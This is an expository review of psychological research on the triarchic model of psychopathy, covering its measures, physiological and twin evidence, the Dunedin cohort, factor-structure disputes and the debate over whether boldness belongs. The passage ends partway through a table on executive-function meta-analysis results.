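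Each scale alone correlates at only 0.2 to 0.3 with the PCL-R total score. Together, the three predict it with a correlation of about 0.5, because each relates mainly to a different part of the checklist. Boldness correlates mainly with the interpersonal facet, meanness with the affective facet and disinhibition with the lifestyle facet. All three help predict the antisocial facet.

The scoring instructions also include a total, the sum of the three scales. Anna and Ben, two invented people, both total 80. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the averages for 862 Brazilian adults, mostly women, recruited through social media (Carvalho, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025, *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms*).

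| | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Ben | 15 | 25 | 40 | 80 |
| Brazilian average | 24 | 11 | 23 | 58 |

Anna and Ben are equally mean, at nearly two standard deviations above the Brazilian average, but they differ widely in boldness and disinhibition. Anna scores higher on boldness than anyone in the Brazilian sample, and her disinhibition is two standard deviations below average. She is persuasive and hard to rattle, keeps her appointments and thinks before she acts. Ben is less confident than most people and has much less self-control, so he is far more likely to have lost jobs and friends.

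The total doesn't show these differences because 35 points of boldness add as much to it as 35 points of disinhibition. Under Patrick's rule, Ben counts as psychopathic because he is both disinhibited and mean, but Anna's status is unclear. The total doesn't show whether a person is callous either, since a kind-hearted daredevil with 50 for boldness, 0 for meanness and 30 for disinhibition would also total 80.

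### Weak fear and weak inhibition

Patrick and his co-authors trace both boldness and meanness partly to a weak fear response. Most children become tense when danger or punishment approaches, a reaction that involves the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. In some children this reaction is weak from the start.

How such a child turns out depends partly on upbringing. If the parents encourage competence, the child may become bold, learning to handle strangers, pressure and physical risk with unusual confidence. If the parents are harsh or abusive and the child forms no close attachments, the same fearlessness may turn into meanness, because neither fear of punishment nor affection for others holds the child back. Patrick adds that bold people may also be especially good at regulating their emotions, and that meanness probably has some genetic causes of its own.

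Disinhibition has a different explanation. The prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, help people check impulses against past experience and likely consequences. When these regions work poorly, people respond to whatever is in front of them. They may do reckless things even if they are easily frightened, because their fear comes too late or is about the wrong thing.

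If this is right, bold people should react weakly to threats. Mean people should show the same pattern less strongly, because fearlessness only partly explains meanness. Disinhibited people should react normally to threats but do worse on measures of attention and control.

### Startle and skin conductance

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and they normally blink harder when looking at something frightening, such as a picture of a gun pointed at them. In a 1993 experiment that Noba describes, Patrick and two colleagues compared two small groups of male prisoners. The 18 who scored high only on the antisocial half of the PCL-R blinked harder during unpleasant pictures, as most people do, but the 17 who scored high on both halves did not.

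Factor 1 mixes meanness with boldness, so this experiment could not separate the two. In a later experiment, researchers measured fearless dominance in 307 young men and compared the 31 highest scorers with the 31 lowest. The high scorers did not show the usual increase in blinking. This is better evidence about boldness, but comparing only the extremes leaves out four-fifths of the sample and exaggerates how well the trait predicts blinking among people in general.

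Other researchers have measured sweating through skin conductance, and Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues (2025) review their work in *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*. Psychopathic offenders tend to sweat less than other offenders while they wait for an electric shock or a loud noise. Among male undergraduates, those high in fearless dominance also sweated less while waiting for a noise, whereas those high in self-centred impulsivity sweated more than others when they had to give a speech. Researchers using the TriPM found that bold people's heart rates reacted less to unpleasant pictures, but found no such effect for meanness or disinhibition.

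It is less certain that these reactions reflect fear in particular. Young men high in fearless dominance had weak skin responses to unpleasant pictures but normal responses to pleasant and neutral ones, as the theory predicts. But boys who scored high on a scale of manipulation and deceit responded weakly even to harmless tones and natural sounds. The prisoners high on Factor 1 in an earlier experiment also responded weakly to both pleasant and unpleasant sounds. A generally weak skin response would explain the boys' and prisoners' results without any special lack of fear.

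### Children waiting for a loud noise

Bertoldi and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,082 twins and triplets from the Los Angeles area, aged 9 or 10. Each child watched numbers count down from 12 on a screen and heard a one-second, 105-decibel burst of noise at zero. Each child went through this three times while the researchers recorded skin conductance during the countdown and after the noise. Parents rated their children's boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Five years later, the parents of 681 of the children rated them again, and most of the teenagers rated themselves.

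As the researchers had predicted, parents rated children who sweated less during the countdown as bolder. But the correlation was only −0.07, so skin conductance accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in boldness. The correlation between boldness and the reaction to the noise itself was −0.06, just short of statistical significance, which by convention requires that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. The correlations for meanness and disinhibition were all smaller than 0.03 in magnitude.

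The follow-up was patchy:

- Parents' later ratings of boldness were related to the child's earlier reaction to the noise (−0.08), but no longer significantly to the reaction during the countdown.
- Teenagers' own ratings of boldness were related only to their reaction to the first of the three noises (−0.10).
- Teenagers who rated themselves as meaner had sweated less during the countdowns (−0.08), although parents' ratings of meanness had no such association at either age.

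Across the three sets of ratings, the researchers tested 18 overall associations between a trait and a skin response. Three were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The two for boldness deserve more weight because the team had predicted them. The boldness scale was also rather unreliable, which shrinks correlations, but correcting for this would move −0.07 only to about −0.09. The result for meanness fits the idea that fearlessness plays a secondary part in it, but a single correlation of −0.08, with nothing similar in the parents' ratings, is weak support.

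The study also failed to extend the result from the students' speeches. The researchers had thought that disinhibited children might sweat more than others, and they did not. (Waiting for a noise and speaking to an audience are different kinds of stress, so this does not show that the earlier finding was wrong.)

Parents' ratings of boldness and skin conductance also seemed to measure different things. Weak skin responses to the noise predicted rule-breaking at 14 or 15, and early boldness ratings predicted aggression. When the researchers used both to predict rule-breaking, each made a small contribution that changed little when the other was included. If both were good measures of one underlying fearlessness, they should have overlapped more. The safest conclusion is that bold people probably react a little less to threats, but that you can't tell much about a particular child's boldness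 from how much they sweat.

### The P3 response

The physiological evidence about disinhibition comes mainly from electrical recordings of the brain. When people watch or listen for an occasional target among many ordinary stimuli, electrodes on the scalp usually pick up a positive wave, called the P3, about a third of a second after the target. According to Noba, impulsive and antisocial people tend to have a smaller P3, and some experiments have also found weaker brain responses just after they make mistakes.

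A small P3 suggests that the brain devoted less processing to the target. This is compatible with weak control, but it is only indirect evidence of a failure of inhibition, because spotting a target does not require holding back an impulse. The weaker response to mistakes is more relevant, since people who barely register their errors will find it harder to correct them.

Evidence on meanness also comes from brain scans, in which children with callous-unemotional traits show weaker amygdala responses to fearful faces. This could mean that they feel little fear themselves or that other people's fear does not move them, and Noba leaves open which is right. Only the first explanation would give meanness the same root as boldness.

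### Twins and upbringing

Twin studies can show whether traits have causes in common. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' boldness scores correlated at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, doubling the difference would suggest that genes account for roughly 40 per cent of the variation. Researchers can make the same comparison across traits, between one twin's meanness and the other twin's disinhibition. A higher correlation in identical pairs would suggest that some genes affect both traits. (The method assumes that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike in ways that matter for the trait.)

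Patrick interprets the twin research as suggesting that disinhibition has different causes from boldness and meanness. That supports the idea of separate fear and inhibition systems, but it fits poorly with people's scores. Among the Los Angeles children, meanness correlated at 0.43 to 0.50 with disinhibition and between −0.03 and 0.20 with boldness, so it seems to have more in common with disinhibition. Some of the overlap between meanness and disinhibition in the TriPM may arise because both scales come from the same inventory, but the Los Angeles researchers used different questions and still found it.

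Childhood adversity might explain why meanness and disinhibition overlap. Moreira, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Complex Links between Psychopathy and Childhood Maltreatment, Emotion Regulation*, describe the two traits as sharing a developmental pathway that may begin in adversity. They surveyed 846 adults, nearly all of them Portuguese, with the TriPM and questions about childhood abuse and neglect, and calculated how strongly each pair of measures correlated after controlling for all the others.

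Disinhibition was associated with emotional, physical and sexual abuse, and meanness with sexual abuse and physical neglect, but all these adjusted correlations were below 0.1. More surprisingly, meanness had no adjusted association with *emotional* neglect. If failed attachment turns fearlessness into meanness, one would expect meanness to be linked to a lack of affection at home.

The survey is not a decisive test of the attachment theory. The researchers also adjusted for difficulties in regulating emotion, and if neglect makes people mean partly by causing such difficulties, the adjustment would hide some of neglect's effect. The adults reported their childhoods from memory, perhaps inaccurately. Even a strong association between neglect and meanness would have been ambiguous, since callous parents may neglect their children and also pass on genes that make them callous.

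### The Dunedin cohort at 18 and 26

The Dunedin Study in New Zealand has followed 1,037 people from birth in 1972 and 1973, so its sample is not limited to prisoners or psychology students. In *Construct Validity of Triarchic Model Traits* (2023), Veltman, Poulton and colleagues, including Patrick, used it to test how stable the three traits are over time. They scored the traits from a general personality questionnaire that participants filled in at 18 and 26. They used no questions about antisocial acts, so the scores can predict crime without circularity. The team also wrote down its hypotheses before seeing the data.

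All three traits were fairly stable between ages 18 and 26. The correlation between scores at the two ages was 0.59 for boldness, 0.62 for meanness and 0.60 for disinhibition. Correcting for the unreliability of the scales would raise each correlation to about 0.8.

Meanness and disinhibition were again correlated, at 0.52 at age 18 and 0.54 at the older age. But meanness at 18 predicted later meanness better than later disinhibition (0.62 against 0.43), and disinhibition at 18 predicted later disinhibition better than later meanness (0.60 against 0.42). So to some extent people kept their own mixture of the two, which is hard to explain if both scales measure a single trait.

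The table shows how the traits correlated with other measures at 26.

| Measure at 26 | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety symptoms | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Antisocial personality symptoms | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Alcohol dependence symptoms | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Resting heart rate | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

The questionnaire relied on participants' own answers, so descriptions from their friends, partners and relatives are a useful check, and these matched the scores. The people describing them tended to rate bold participants as outgoing, mean ones as disagreeable, and disinhibited ones as careless and easily upset.

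The heart-rate results offer some support for the fear account, since a low resting heart rate is a possible sign of weak reactivity. Boldness had the strongest correlation with heart rate at both ages, and meanness had a weaker one. But when the researchers used all three traits at 18 to predict heart rate at 26, meanness was the better predictor, with a standardised weight of −0.13 against −0.07 for boldness. Together, the traits explained only 2 per cent of the variation.

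When the team entered all three traits at 18 together, meanness predicted alcohol dependence at 26 more strongly than disinhibition did (with weights of 0.25 and 0.16), although they had expected disinhibition to be the main predictor of addiction. Meanness was also the stronger predictor of antisocial personality symptoms (0.31 against 0.19). The analysis did not control for the participants' behaviour at 18, so it doesn't establish that meanness caused the later problems. But among the Brazilian adults, Carvalho and colleagues found that meanness predicted neither antisocial behaviour nor substance abuse once they controlled for the other two traits, though few people in that sample reported much antisocial behaviour.

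Veltman and colleagues were also surprised by how strongly boldness was associated with antisocial behaviour, which bears on whether boldness belongs in psychopathy. Bolder participants admitted to more kinds of crime, with correlations of 0.24 at age 18 and 0.19 at 26. Yet boldness was unrelated to convictions (0.03 and −0.01), while meanness and disinhibition were associated with both admitted crime and convictions. Bold offenders may be better at staying out of court, commit less serious offences, or be less embarrassed about admitting crimes to an interviewer.

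## Does the three-part model hold up, and does boldness belong in it?

If psychopathy consists of three traits and the TriPM measures them, people's answers to its 58 statements should fall into three groups. Many researchers who checked this found more than three. Others found three, but only by giving the model a lot of statistical leeway. Critics also doubt that boldness has much to do with psychopathy.

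### Seven factors instead of three

Roy, Vize and colleagues (2021), in *Triarchic or Septarchic?*, tested the TriPM on 1,064 adults who took part online, then on four more community samples of about 500 to 600 people and on 150 male offenders. In the first sample, a model with three factors scored 0.76 on a fit index where 0.90 is acceptable. In the others it scored between 0.72 and 0.75. A model with seven factors scored 0.92 in the first sample and fitted the others tolerably well. Each TriPM scale had split into two or three parts:

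| TriPM scale | Factors within it |
|---|---|
| Boldness | Leadership; stress immunity; positive self-image |
| Meanness | Callousness; enjoyment of hurting others |
| Disinhibition | Impulsivity; overt antisocial behaviour |

The seven-factor model left out 18 statements that fitted badly, but the three-factor model reached only about 0.78 even without those statements. A model that treated the seven factors as subdivisions of boldness, meanness and disinhibition scored 0.84, which is better than the plain three-factor version but still too low.

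The meanness scale covers both callousness and enjoyment of hurting others, but enjoyment of hurting others correlated more strongly with antisocial behaviour (0.80) than with callousness (0.57). Being unmoved by someone's pain and taking pleasure in it therefore seem to be rather different traits. This matters to anyone interested in people who lack concern for others, because a high meanness score could come from either trait.

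Much of the difference in disinhibition between offenders and other people comes from offenders agreeing with statements that they steal and rob. Offenders scored 1.45 standard deviations higher on the whole disinhibition scale, 1.90 higher on antisocial behaviour alone, and only 0.43 higher on impulsivity. A researcher who used only the full scale might wrongly conclude that offenders are extremely impulsive.

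### Can one questionnaire refute the model?

Patrick and 21 co-authors replied that this kind of analysis is too demanding for a short questionnaire. They had designed the TriPM scales to measure broad traits, so they drew the statements from many parts of much longer inventories. The 19 boldness statements come from a 130-item inventory with nine parts. Three are about persuasiveness, and two come from each of the other eight parts. Two statements about optimism will correlate more with each other than with two about physical courage, so a factor analysis will find clusters, but these may be accidents of which statements were chosen for the short version. To illustrate this, Patrick's group ran the same analysis on a short questionnaire for the "Big Five", the broad traits that most personality psychologists use.

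This is a good defence of the boldness scale as a summary. Its scores correlate at 0.95 with those on the full inventory, although that figure is partly inflated because the inventory includes the same 19 statements. The same argument is a good defence of the triarchic model, which is a claim about people and doesn't depend on a particular set of 58 statements. Researchers can measure the three traits in other ways, as the Dunedin team did with a general personality questionnaire.

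But other questionnaires have the same problem. In *Examining the factor structure and validity of the Triarchic Model of Psychopathy*, Collison, Miller and Lynam (2021) gave 431 people the TriPM and several alternative measures of the three traits. A three-factor model fitted every measure poorly, and the best solutions had between five and seven factors. In *Examining the Validity and Factor Structure of the Triarchic Model of Psychopathy*, Van Til, Sharpe and colleagues (2022) settled on six factors for the TriPM. The critics agree that three factors are too few, but not on how many there should be.

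Patrick's group did get three factors to fit. Their version allowed every statement to reflect all three traits to some extent, and 153 pairs of statements to correlate for reasons outside the model. In a rejoinder, *The Perils of Untested Assumptions in Theory Testing* (2021), Roy, Vize and colleagues counted 388 adjustable numbers in that version, against 101 in their own. Patrick's version fitted their samples adequately, but between 40 and 65 per cent of the 153 correlations were not statistically significant. They also pointed out that TriPM users simply add up the answers on each scale, which involves none of these adjustments.

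A more serious problem for the model is that the questionnaires separate meanness from disinhibition poorly. When Collison and colleagues forced the TriPM into three factors, one factor correlated at 0.97 with the boldness scale. Another matched meanness moderately well. The last correlated at 0.95 with disinhibition and at 0.86 with meanness. Sleep, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network*, pooled the research on the TriPM and found that meanness and disinhibition also have very similar correlations with other measures. The Dunedin participants kept their own mixtures of the two traits from age 18 to 26, so the traits are probably distinct. Still, boldness, which critics most want to remove, is the easiest of the three to tell apart from the others.

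### Four factors, with and without boldness

The four-factor model that Roy and colleagues built from TriPM statements in 2025, to match the PCL-R's facets, includes little boldness. Only one of its statements, about being able to convince people to do things, came from the boldness scale. Among the public, that statement had a loading of just 0.31, while most of the others had loadings above 0.6. The researchers suggest that its loading was low because it doesn't describe anything harmful. That is probably right, but it also means that boldness was bound to be mostly left out. In the PCL-R model, every feature of psychopathy is pathological, so anyone choosing statements to fit it will omit most signs of confidence and calm.

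The same data give another reason not to rely on the TriPM total. The British prisoners scored higher than the public on disinhibition but lower on boldness and meanness, and the total score did not distinguish the two groups. Perhaps the prisoners described themselves too kindly. The groups also differed in age, sex and nationality, so this is weak evidence about prisoners.

In *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026) divide psychopathy into boldness, an affective factor (callous and remorseless), an interpersonal factor (manipulative and deceitful) and disinhibition. This is in effect Cooke and Michie's three-factor model with boldness added. The four factors came from an earlier analysis of several kinds of measure in the same Dunedin population.

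Their sample may have made boldness look more distinct than it is. The researchers advertised for people with at least one of several features, including a criminal conviction, problems with drugs or anger, and being charming, adventurous or good at conning people. Because one feature was enough, an adventurous volunteer did not also need a criminal record. Recruiting people this way can make two traits look less closely related than they are in the population.

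Dickison and colleagues then recorded the brain waves of 231 of these volunteers during tasks involving conflict, stopping and reward. They expected bold people to show weaker responses linked to fear and anxiety and stronger responses to reward. None of the four factors correlated significantly with the brain measures, though they correlated as expected with questionnaires about similar tendencies. So boldness can appear as a separate factor in a broad enough set of measures, but this study adds no evidence that it has a biological basis of its own.

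### What is "central" in a network of symptoms?

Verschuere, van Ghesel Grothe and colleagues (2018), in *What Features of Psychopathy Might Be Central?*, looked for the core of psychopathy without assuming any underlying factors. They drew each of the 20 PCL-R items as a point and each correlation between two items as a line, with thicker lines for stronger correlations. An item is "central" in this sense if it has strong connections to many others. The simplest measure, called strength, adds up an item's correlations with all the rest:

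strengthᵢ = Σⱼ |rᵢⱼ|

Suppose a network has only three items. Callousness correlates at 0.5 with lack of remorse and at 0.4 with lying, while lack of remorse and lying correlate at 0.3. Callousness is the most central item because it has the highest strength, 0.9 (0.5 + 0.4), compared with 0.8 for lack of remorse and 0.7 for lying. The team also used a second measure, closeness, which is based on how short the paths are from one item to all the others.

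They had ratings of 7,450 offenders in three samples.

| Sample | Offenders | Most central items | Least central items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five US states | 1,559 | Callousness, then shallow emotion | Many short marriages; revoked release |
| Wisconsin prisons | 3,954 | Callousness | Many short marriages; revoked release; no realistic goals |
| Dutch forensic patients | 1,937 | Irresponsibility; living off others | Many short marriages; promiscuity; shallow emotion |

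The ranking was very stable within each sample, where the researchers could discard more than 85 per cent of the people without changing it much, but it was less stable across samples. The two American rankings of strength correlated at 0.60, but the Dutch ranking correlated at only 0.42 with the Wisconsin ranking and 0.15 with the five-state ranking.

The Dutch offenders were psychiatric patients, and clinicians had scored them to help decide on their treatment and detention. Severe mental illness does not seem to explain the difference, because irresponsibility and living off others were still the most central items among 357 patients without it. Perhaps some items work differently in the Netherlands. Few Dutch people marry more than twice before they are 30, so 78 per cent of the patients scored zero on the item for many short marriages. Dutch clinicians regard a callous lack of empathy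 as typical of psychopathy, although it was not the most central item in their ratings of patients.

The American results give some support to putting callousness at the heart of psychopathy. Neither impulsivity nor the items about crime were among the most central items in any sample. These results call for some caution, because a rater who decides that a prisoner is cold may score him more harshly on everything else, and one especially cruel crime can raise several ratings at once. Most prisoners are also fairly impulsive, and a trait that varies little within a group tends to correlate weakly with other traits there.

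Callousness can be central to the network without causing the other features or being necessary for psychopathy. If all the correlations are positive and every item has equal weight, ranking items by strength gives the same order as ranking them by their correlation with the total score. Hare used a similar rule when he dropped Cleckley's signs of good adjustment, so a network of the items he kept cannot show whether calmness belongs in psychopathy. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest repeating the analysis with the PPI.

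### The case against boldness

The modern dispute began in earnest with Miller and Lynam's *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* (2012). A nomological network is the pattern of correlations a measure should have if it measures what its designers intended. A measure of psychopathy should correlate with other measures of psychopathy and with antisocial behaviour. Miller and Lynam pooled studies of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) and concluded that fearless dominance largely lacked these correlations. A 2013 meta-analysis by Marcus and colleagues similarly found that fearless dominance was only weakly related to PCL-R scores and was associated with good adjustment.

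Sleep and colleagues' later analysis extended the finding to the TriPM. Boldness correlated most strongly with signs of healthy functioning and only weakly with antisocial and impulsive behaviour, while meanness and disinhibition correlated with most of the things one would expect. In the pooled research, boldness correlates at −0.60 with neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and at 0.58 with extraversion. A critic could fairly say that bold people are those psychologists already called "stable extraverts".

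Fuller, Gatner and Douglas (2022), in *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier*, add that boldness has done little to improve the prediction of antisocial outcomes beyond meanness and disinhibition. Their more basic objection is that self-assurance and resilience are odd symptoms for a personality disorder, which is supposed to involve distress or some failure to function.

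Most of this research relies on students and fairly young adults, but the general pattern seems to hold in older adults. Waikel (2024, *Validity, Stability, and Change in Psychopathic Traits in Older Adults*) studied 1,630 people aged 55 to 64 and found that psychopathic traits had much the same correlates as in younger samples.

The findings are mixed. Fuller and colleagues also list studies in which bolder people reported more misconduct at school, more substance use and more antisocial behaviour in general. Bolder participants in the Dunedin study also admitted to somewhat more crime. These associations are small, but we would not expect them if boldness simply made people well adjusted.

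### The case for boldness

*The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* (Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues, 2012) disputed Miller and Lynam's conclusions. Scott Lilienfeld had co-designed the PPI and Patrick the triarchic model, so both had a stake in the dispute, but Cleckley's earlier account of psychopathy supported their case. If the PCL-R hardly measures the calm and charm of Cleckley's patients, its weak correlation with boldness may reflect a fault in the PCL-R.

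A later meta-analysis therefore left the PCL-R out. It covered 32 samples with 10,693 people and found an average correlation of 0.39 between boldness and other measures of psychopathy, and 0.44 for the best-validated measures. It also found no good evidence that boldness was less closely related to psychopathy than meanness or disinhibition were.

How impressive this is depends on what those other measures contain. Suppose a designer believes in all three traits and creates a psychopathy score by adding them up with equal weight. Meanness and disinhibition correlate at 0.5, and boldness correlates at zero with both. The variance of the total is 3 (one for each trait) plus 2 × 0.5 for the overlap, which makes 4, so its standard deviation is 2. The correlations with the total are then:

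- boldness: 1 / 2 = 0.50
- meanness: (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75
- disinhibition: (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

Boldness correlates at 0.50 with the "psychopathy" total only because the designer included it. If another designer leaves it out, the correlation drops to zero, even though the people are the same. Real questionnaires are messier, but the same reasoning weakens the correlations that both sides cite. Boldness's low correlations with the PCL-R partly reflect Hare's decision to drop signs of good adjustment, and its higher correlations with other measures may partly reflect their designers' decisions to include them.

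Evidence that boldness helps to predict PCL-R scores is more persuasive, because Hare did not design the PCL-R to capture boldness. *Are Fearless Dominance Traits Superfluous in Operationalizing Psychopathy?* tested this in 1,565 adult offenders and found that boldness improved the prediction beyond the offenders' other psychopathic traits. Boldness correlates mainly with the interpersonal facet, so part of what it adds is probably the glib charm and grandiosity that Hare kept in the PCL-R.

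Researchers have also asked experts what a typical psychopath is like. Verschuere and colleagues describe a study in which raters judged 33 features and considered 25 of them highly typical. The top five were lack of remorse, lack of empathy, self-centredness, manipulation and lack of emotional depth. The ratings don't discriminate very well, since most of the features were rated highly typical, but none of the top five is about confidence or calm. Other studies have found that clinicians and researchers regard at least some aspects of boldness as typical, and Fuller and colleagues cite results on both sides. Such ratings are good evidence of what experts mean by "psychopath", but weaker evidence of whether the traits occur together, because experts can have a clear idea of a kind of person who is rare.

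### The DSM-5 specifier

Boldness has a small official place in the DSM-5. Under the manual's alternative scheme for personality disorders, a clinician who diagnoses antisocial personality disorder can add the specifier "with psychopathic features", which consists of low anxiousness, low social withdrawal and high attention-seeking. The manual describes the result as a "bold interpersonal style that may mask maladaptive behaviors".

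The specifier's three parts do not work well together. In earlier research that Fuller and colleagues review, attention-seeking was associated with higher scores on the PCL-R's interpersonal and emotional traits, while low anxiousness was sometimes associated with lower psychopathy scores. Callous people also tended to be more withdrawn. This may be because people who care little about others don't seek their company, but it is a problem for the specifier, which treats sociability as a sign of psychopathy.

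Fuller and colleagues tested the specifier in 224 Canadian undergraduates and 306 adults who reported committing crimes in the previous five years. They compared its three parts with psychopathic traits, antisocial behaviour, substance use and problems at work, and found limited evidence of validity for two of the three. All the measures were self-reported, and the adults were online workers, most of them with full-time jobs, so the result may not apply to people whom clinicians diagnose.

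Most earlier studies found that the specifier improved predictions only of boldness, the trait it is meant to measure. One study found that it also helped to predict the PCL-R's interpersonal traits beyond the standard diagnosis. The specifier may therefore reasonably describe a style that some antisocial people have, but there is much less reason to treat a higher score as a sign of more severe psychopathy.

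### Does boldness matter only in combination?

A clinician can use the specifier only for someone who already has antisocial personality disorder. This fits a common argument for including boldness in psychopathy, which is that boldness does no harm in a decent person but makes a callous or reckless one more dangerous. For example, a relaxed swindler is less likely to give himself away than a nervous one.

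Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Personality Disorders as Emergent Interpersonal Syndromes*, turn this into a general theory. They note that lively, persuasive people also tend to be somewhat warmer than average, so we assume without thinking that a charismatic person is probably kind. Someone who is charismatic and cold exploits that assumption. On this theory, the combination affects other people in ways that neither trait does alone, and a low correlation between the traits makes the combination more deceptive because people seldom meet it.

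Statisticians call such an effect an interaction and test for it by adding a product to the equation:

harm = b₀ + b₁M + b₂B + b₃(M × B)

M and B are a person's meanness and boldness, in standard deviations above or below average. The effect of boldness depends on how mean the person is, with each extra standard deviation of boldness changing harm by b₂ + b₃M. If, for example, b₂ is 0 and b₃ is 0.1, boldness makes no difference in someone of average meanness. In someone whose meanness is two standard deviations above average, each extra standard deviation of boldness adds 0.2 standard deviations of harm, and in someone two below average, it reduces harm by the same amount.

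If meanness and boldness are unrelated, the overall correlation between boldness and harm in this example is zero. The weak correlations that meta-analyses found between boldness and antisocial behaviour are therefore not evidence against the combination theory. Neither is the poor incremental validity that Fuller and colleagues mention, because tests of incremental validity normally leave out the product of boldness and meanness.

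But the defenders need to show that b₃ is greater than zero, which is difficult. A study with 300 participants would detect an interaction of 0.1 only about four times in ten, and raising the chance to 80 per cent would take nearly 800. Measurement error increases the required sample further, because the product contains the errors in both scales. If each scale has a reliability of 0.80, the product's reliability is about 0.64 and the study needs more than 1,200 people. Community samples of that size include few psychopathic people, for whom the prediction matters most.

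Whether boldness and meanness appear to interact also depends on whether researchers compare risks by subtraction or by division. Suppose 2 per cent of kind, timid people commit fraud, meanness doubles the risk and boldness raises it by half. The rate is then 3 per cent for kind, bold people, 4 per cent for mean, timid people and 6 per cent for mean, bold people. Boldness adds one percentage point among kind people and two among mean people, which looks like an interaction, but it multiplies the risk by 1.5 in both groups, which does not. For a test to be convincing, researchers have to state beforehand which comparison they will use.

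A test of the theory also has to measure the right kind of harm. Arrests are a poor measure if bold people are better at avoiding them. The theory is about how people respond to a bold, callous person, so it would be better to measure how much others trust him and how much this later harms them. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which students watched 30-second clips and rated people with histrionic traits (dramatic and attention-seeking) as especially likeable, although such people often have troubled relationships. This shows that first impressions can mislead, but the experiment concerned a different disorder and didn't compare combinations of traits. Lilienfeld and colleagues call their evidence for the theory provisional, which seems right, because the claim that boldness matters *only* alongside meanness or disinhibition still lacks a strong test.

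### What makes a trait part of a syndrome?

Much of the quarrel over boldness is about the word "syndrome". Lilienfeld and colleagues distinguish several things it can mean.

In a classical syndrome, the features tend to occur in the same people, as sudden terror and a racing heart do in panic disorder. Meanness and disinhibition fit this pattern well, but boldness fits it poorly.

A taxonic syndrome is a rare set of features that indicates a distinct underlying condition, even if the features are unrelated in the general population. Gerstmann's syndrome, for example, combines trouble with arithmetic, writing, telling left from right and recognising one's own fingers. Few people have any of these difficulties, but someone with all four probably has a specific neurological problem. If psychopathy were a syndrome of this kind, boldness could belong in it without correlating with its other features,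 but researchers have found no separate class of psychopaths.

Some researchers think of disorders as networks in which the features cause one another, as when poor sleep worsens concentration. Callousness might lead to early misbehaviour, but Verschuere and colleagues measured each person only once, so they could not test this. On the network view, boldness would be part of psychopathy if it made people more callous or reckless over time, or if callousness or recklessness made them bolder.

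Finally, Lilienfeld and colleagues propose an "emergent interpersonal syndrome," in which unrelated traits belong together because of their combined effect on other people. Boldness would belong if the interactions turned out to be real. The idea is coherent and explains why people noticed psychopaths long before anyone measured how the traits correlate, but it could admit too many traits. Intelligence and good looks also make a callous person more dangerous, yet few psychologists would call either a symptom of psychopathy. Including boldness therefore requires a further reason, for example that boldness and meanness both arise from weak fear, but the physiological evidence for that is thin.

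More data could answer the factual questions of which traits go together, what causes them and what they do in combination. But two researchers could agree on every correlation and still disagree about whether to call a callous, timid, impulsive man a psychopath. A strict follower of Cleckley might want to remove disinhibition or meanness from the model rather than boldness, because Cleckley did not think that psychopaths were driven by strong impulses, and most of his patients were not especially cruel.

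As with the PCL-R's cut-off, the definition of psychopathy can determine what a study finds. If people must be bold to count as psychopaths, studies will find that psychopaths are calm, because calmness is part of boldness. To learn whether callousness goes with calmness or with poor self-control, researchers have to measure each trait separately, without first classifying people as psychopaths.

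## Can people be callous without being impulsive?

Some people are callous without being impulsive, though most callous people are more impulsive than average. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, a meta-analysis by West, Du and colleagues (2025), used 0.49 as its general figure for the correlation between the TriPM's meanness and disinhibition scales. The Dunedin and Los Angeles researchers found similar correlations. The correlation was higher in two other studies, at 0.53 in *As Far as the Eye Can See* and 0.62 in *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning*.

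A correlation of 0.49 allows many exceptions. If both traits follow a bell curve, the most callous tenth of the population have an average disinhibition 0.86 standard deviations above the general average, but about 17 per cent of them are below the general average. The table shows how this share depends on the correlation.

| Correlation | Share of the most callous tenth who are below average in disinhibition | Share who are at least one standard deviation below |
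|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.49 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.57 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.62 | 9% | 0.5% |

The row for 0.57 corrects for measurement error, which makes traits look less closely related than they are. The two scales in *Dissociable Effects* had reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.87, and dividing the observed correlation of 0.49 by the square root of their product gives 0.57.

The last column matters because someone slightly below average in disinhibition is not especially self-controlled. In a city of a million adults, 100,000 are in the most callous tenth. If the correlation is 0.49, about 17,000 of them are less impulsive than average, and roughly 1,900 are much less impulsive. Real scores would give somewhat different numbers because meanness scores don't form a bell curve; most people score near the bottom of the scale.

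"Impulsive" can also mean several things. *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors*, a meta-analysis, found that questionnaires about impulsiveness measure three factors, related to negative emotion, weak constraint and sensation-seeking. A callous man may therefore seek thrills, such as driving too fast, but never lose his temper and always pay his rent on time.

### Tests of self-control

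Questionnaires measure only how impulsive people say they are. Psychologists can also test executive functions, the mental abilities used to pursue a goal despite distractions. To test inhibition, they may show someone the word "red" printed in blue and ask for the colour of the ink. To test planning, they may ask for the shortest series of moves that solves a puzzle. Other tests require people to switch between rules or keep information in mind.

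*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) pooled 50 studies with 5,694 participants. It reports results as Cohen's d, which here is the difference in performance between people high and low on a trait, in standard deviations. Negative values mean that people high on the trait did worse.

| | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.29 |
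| Inhibition | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Planning | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.46 |
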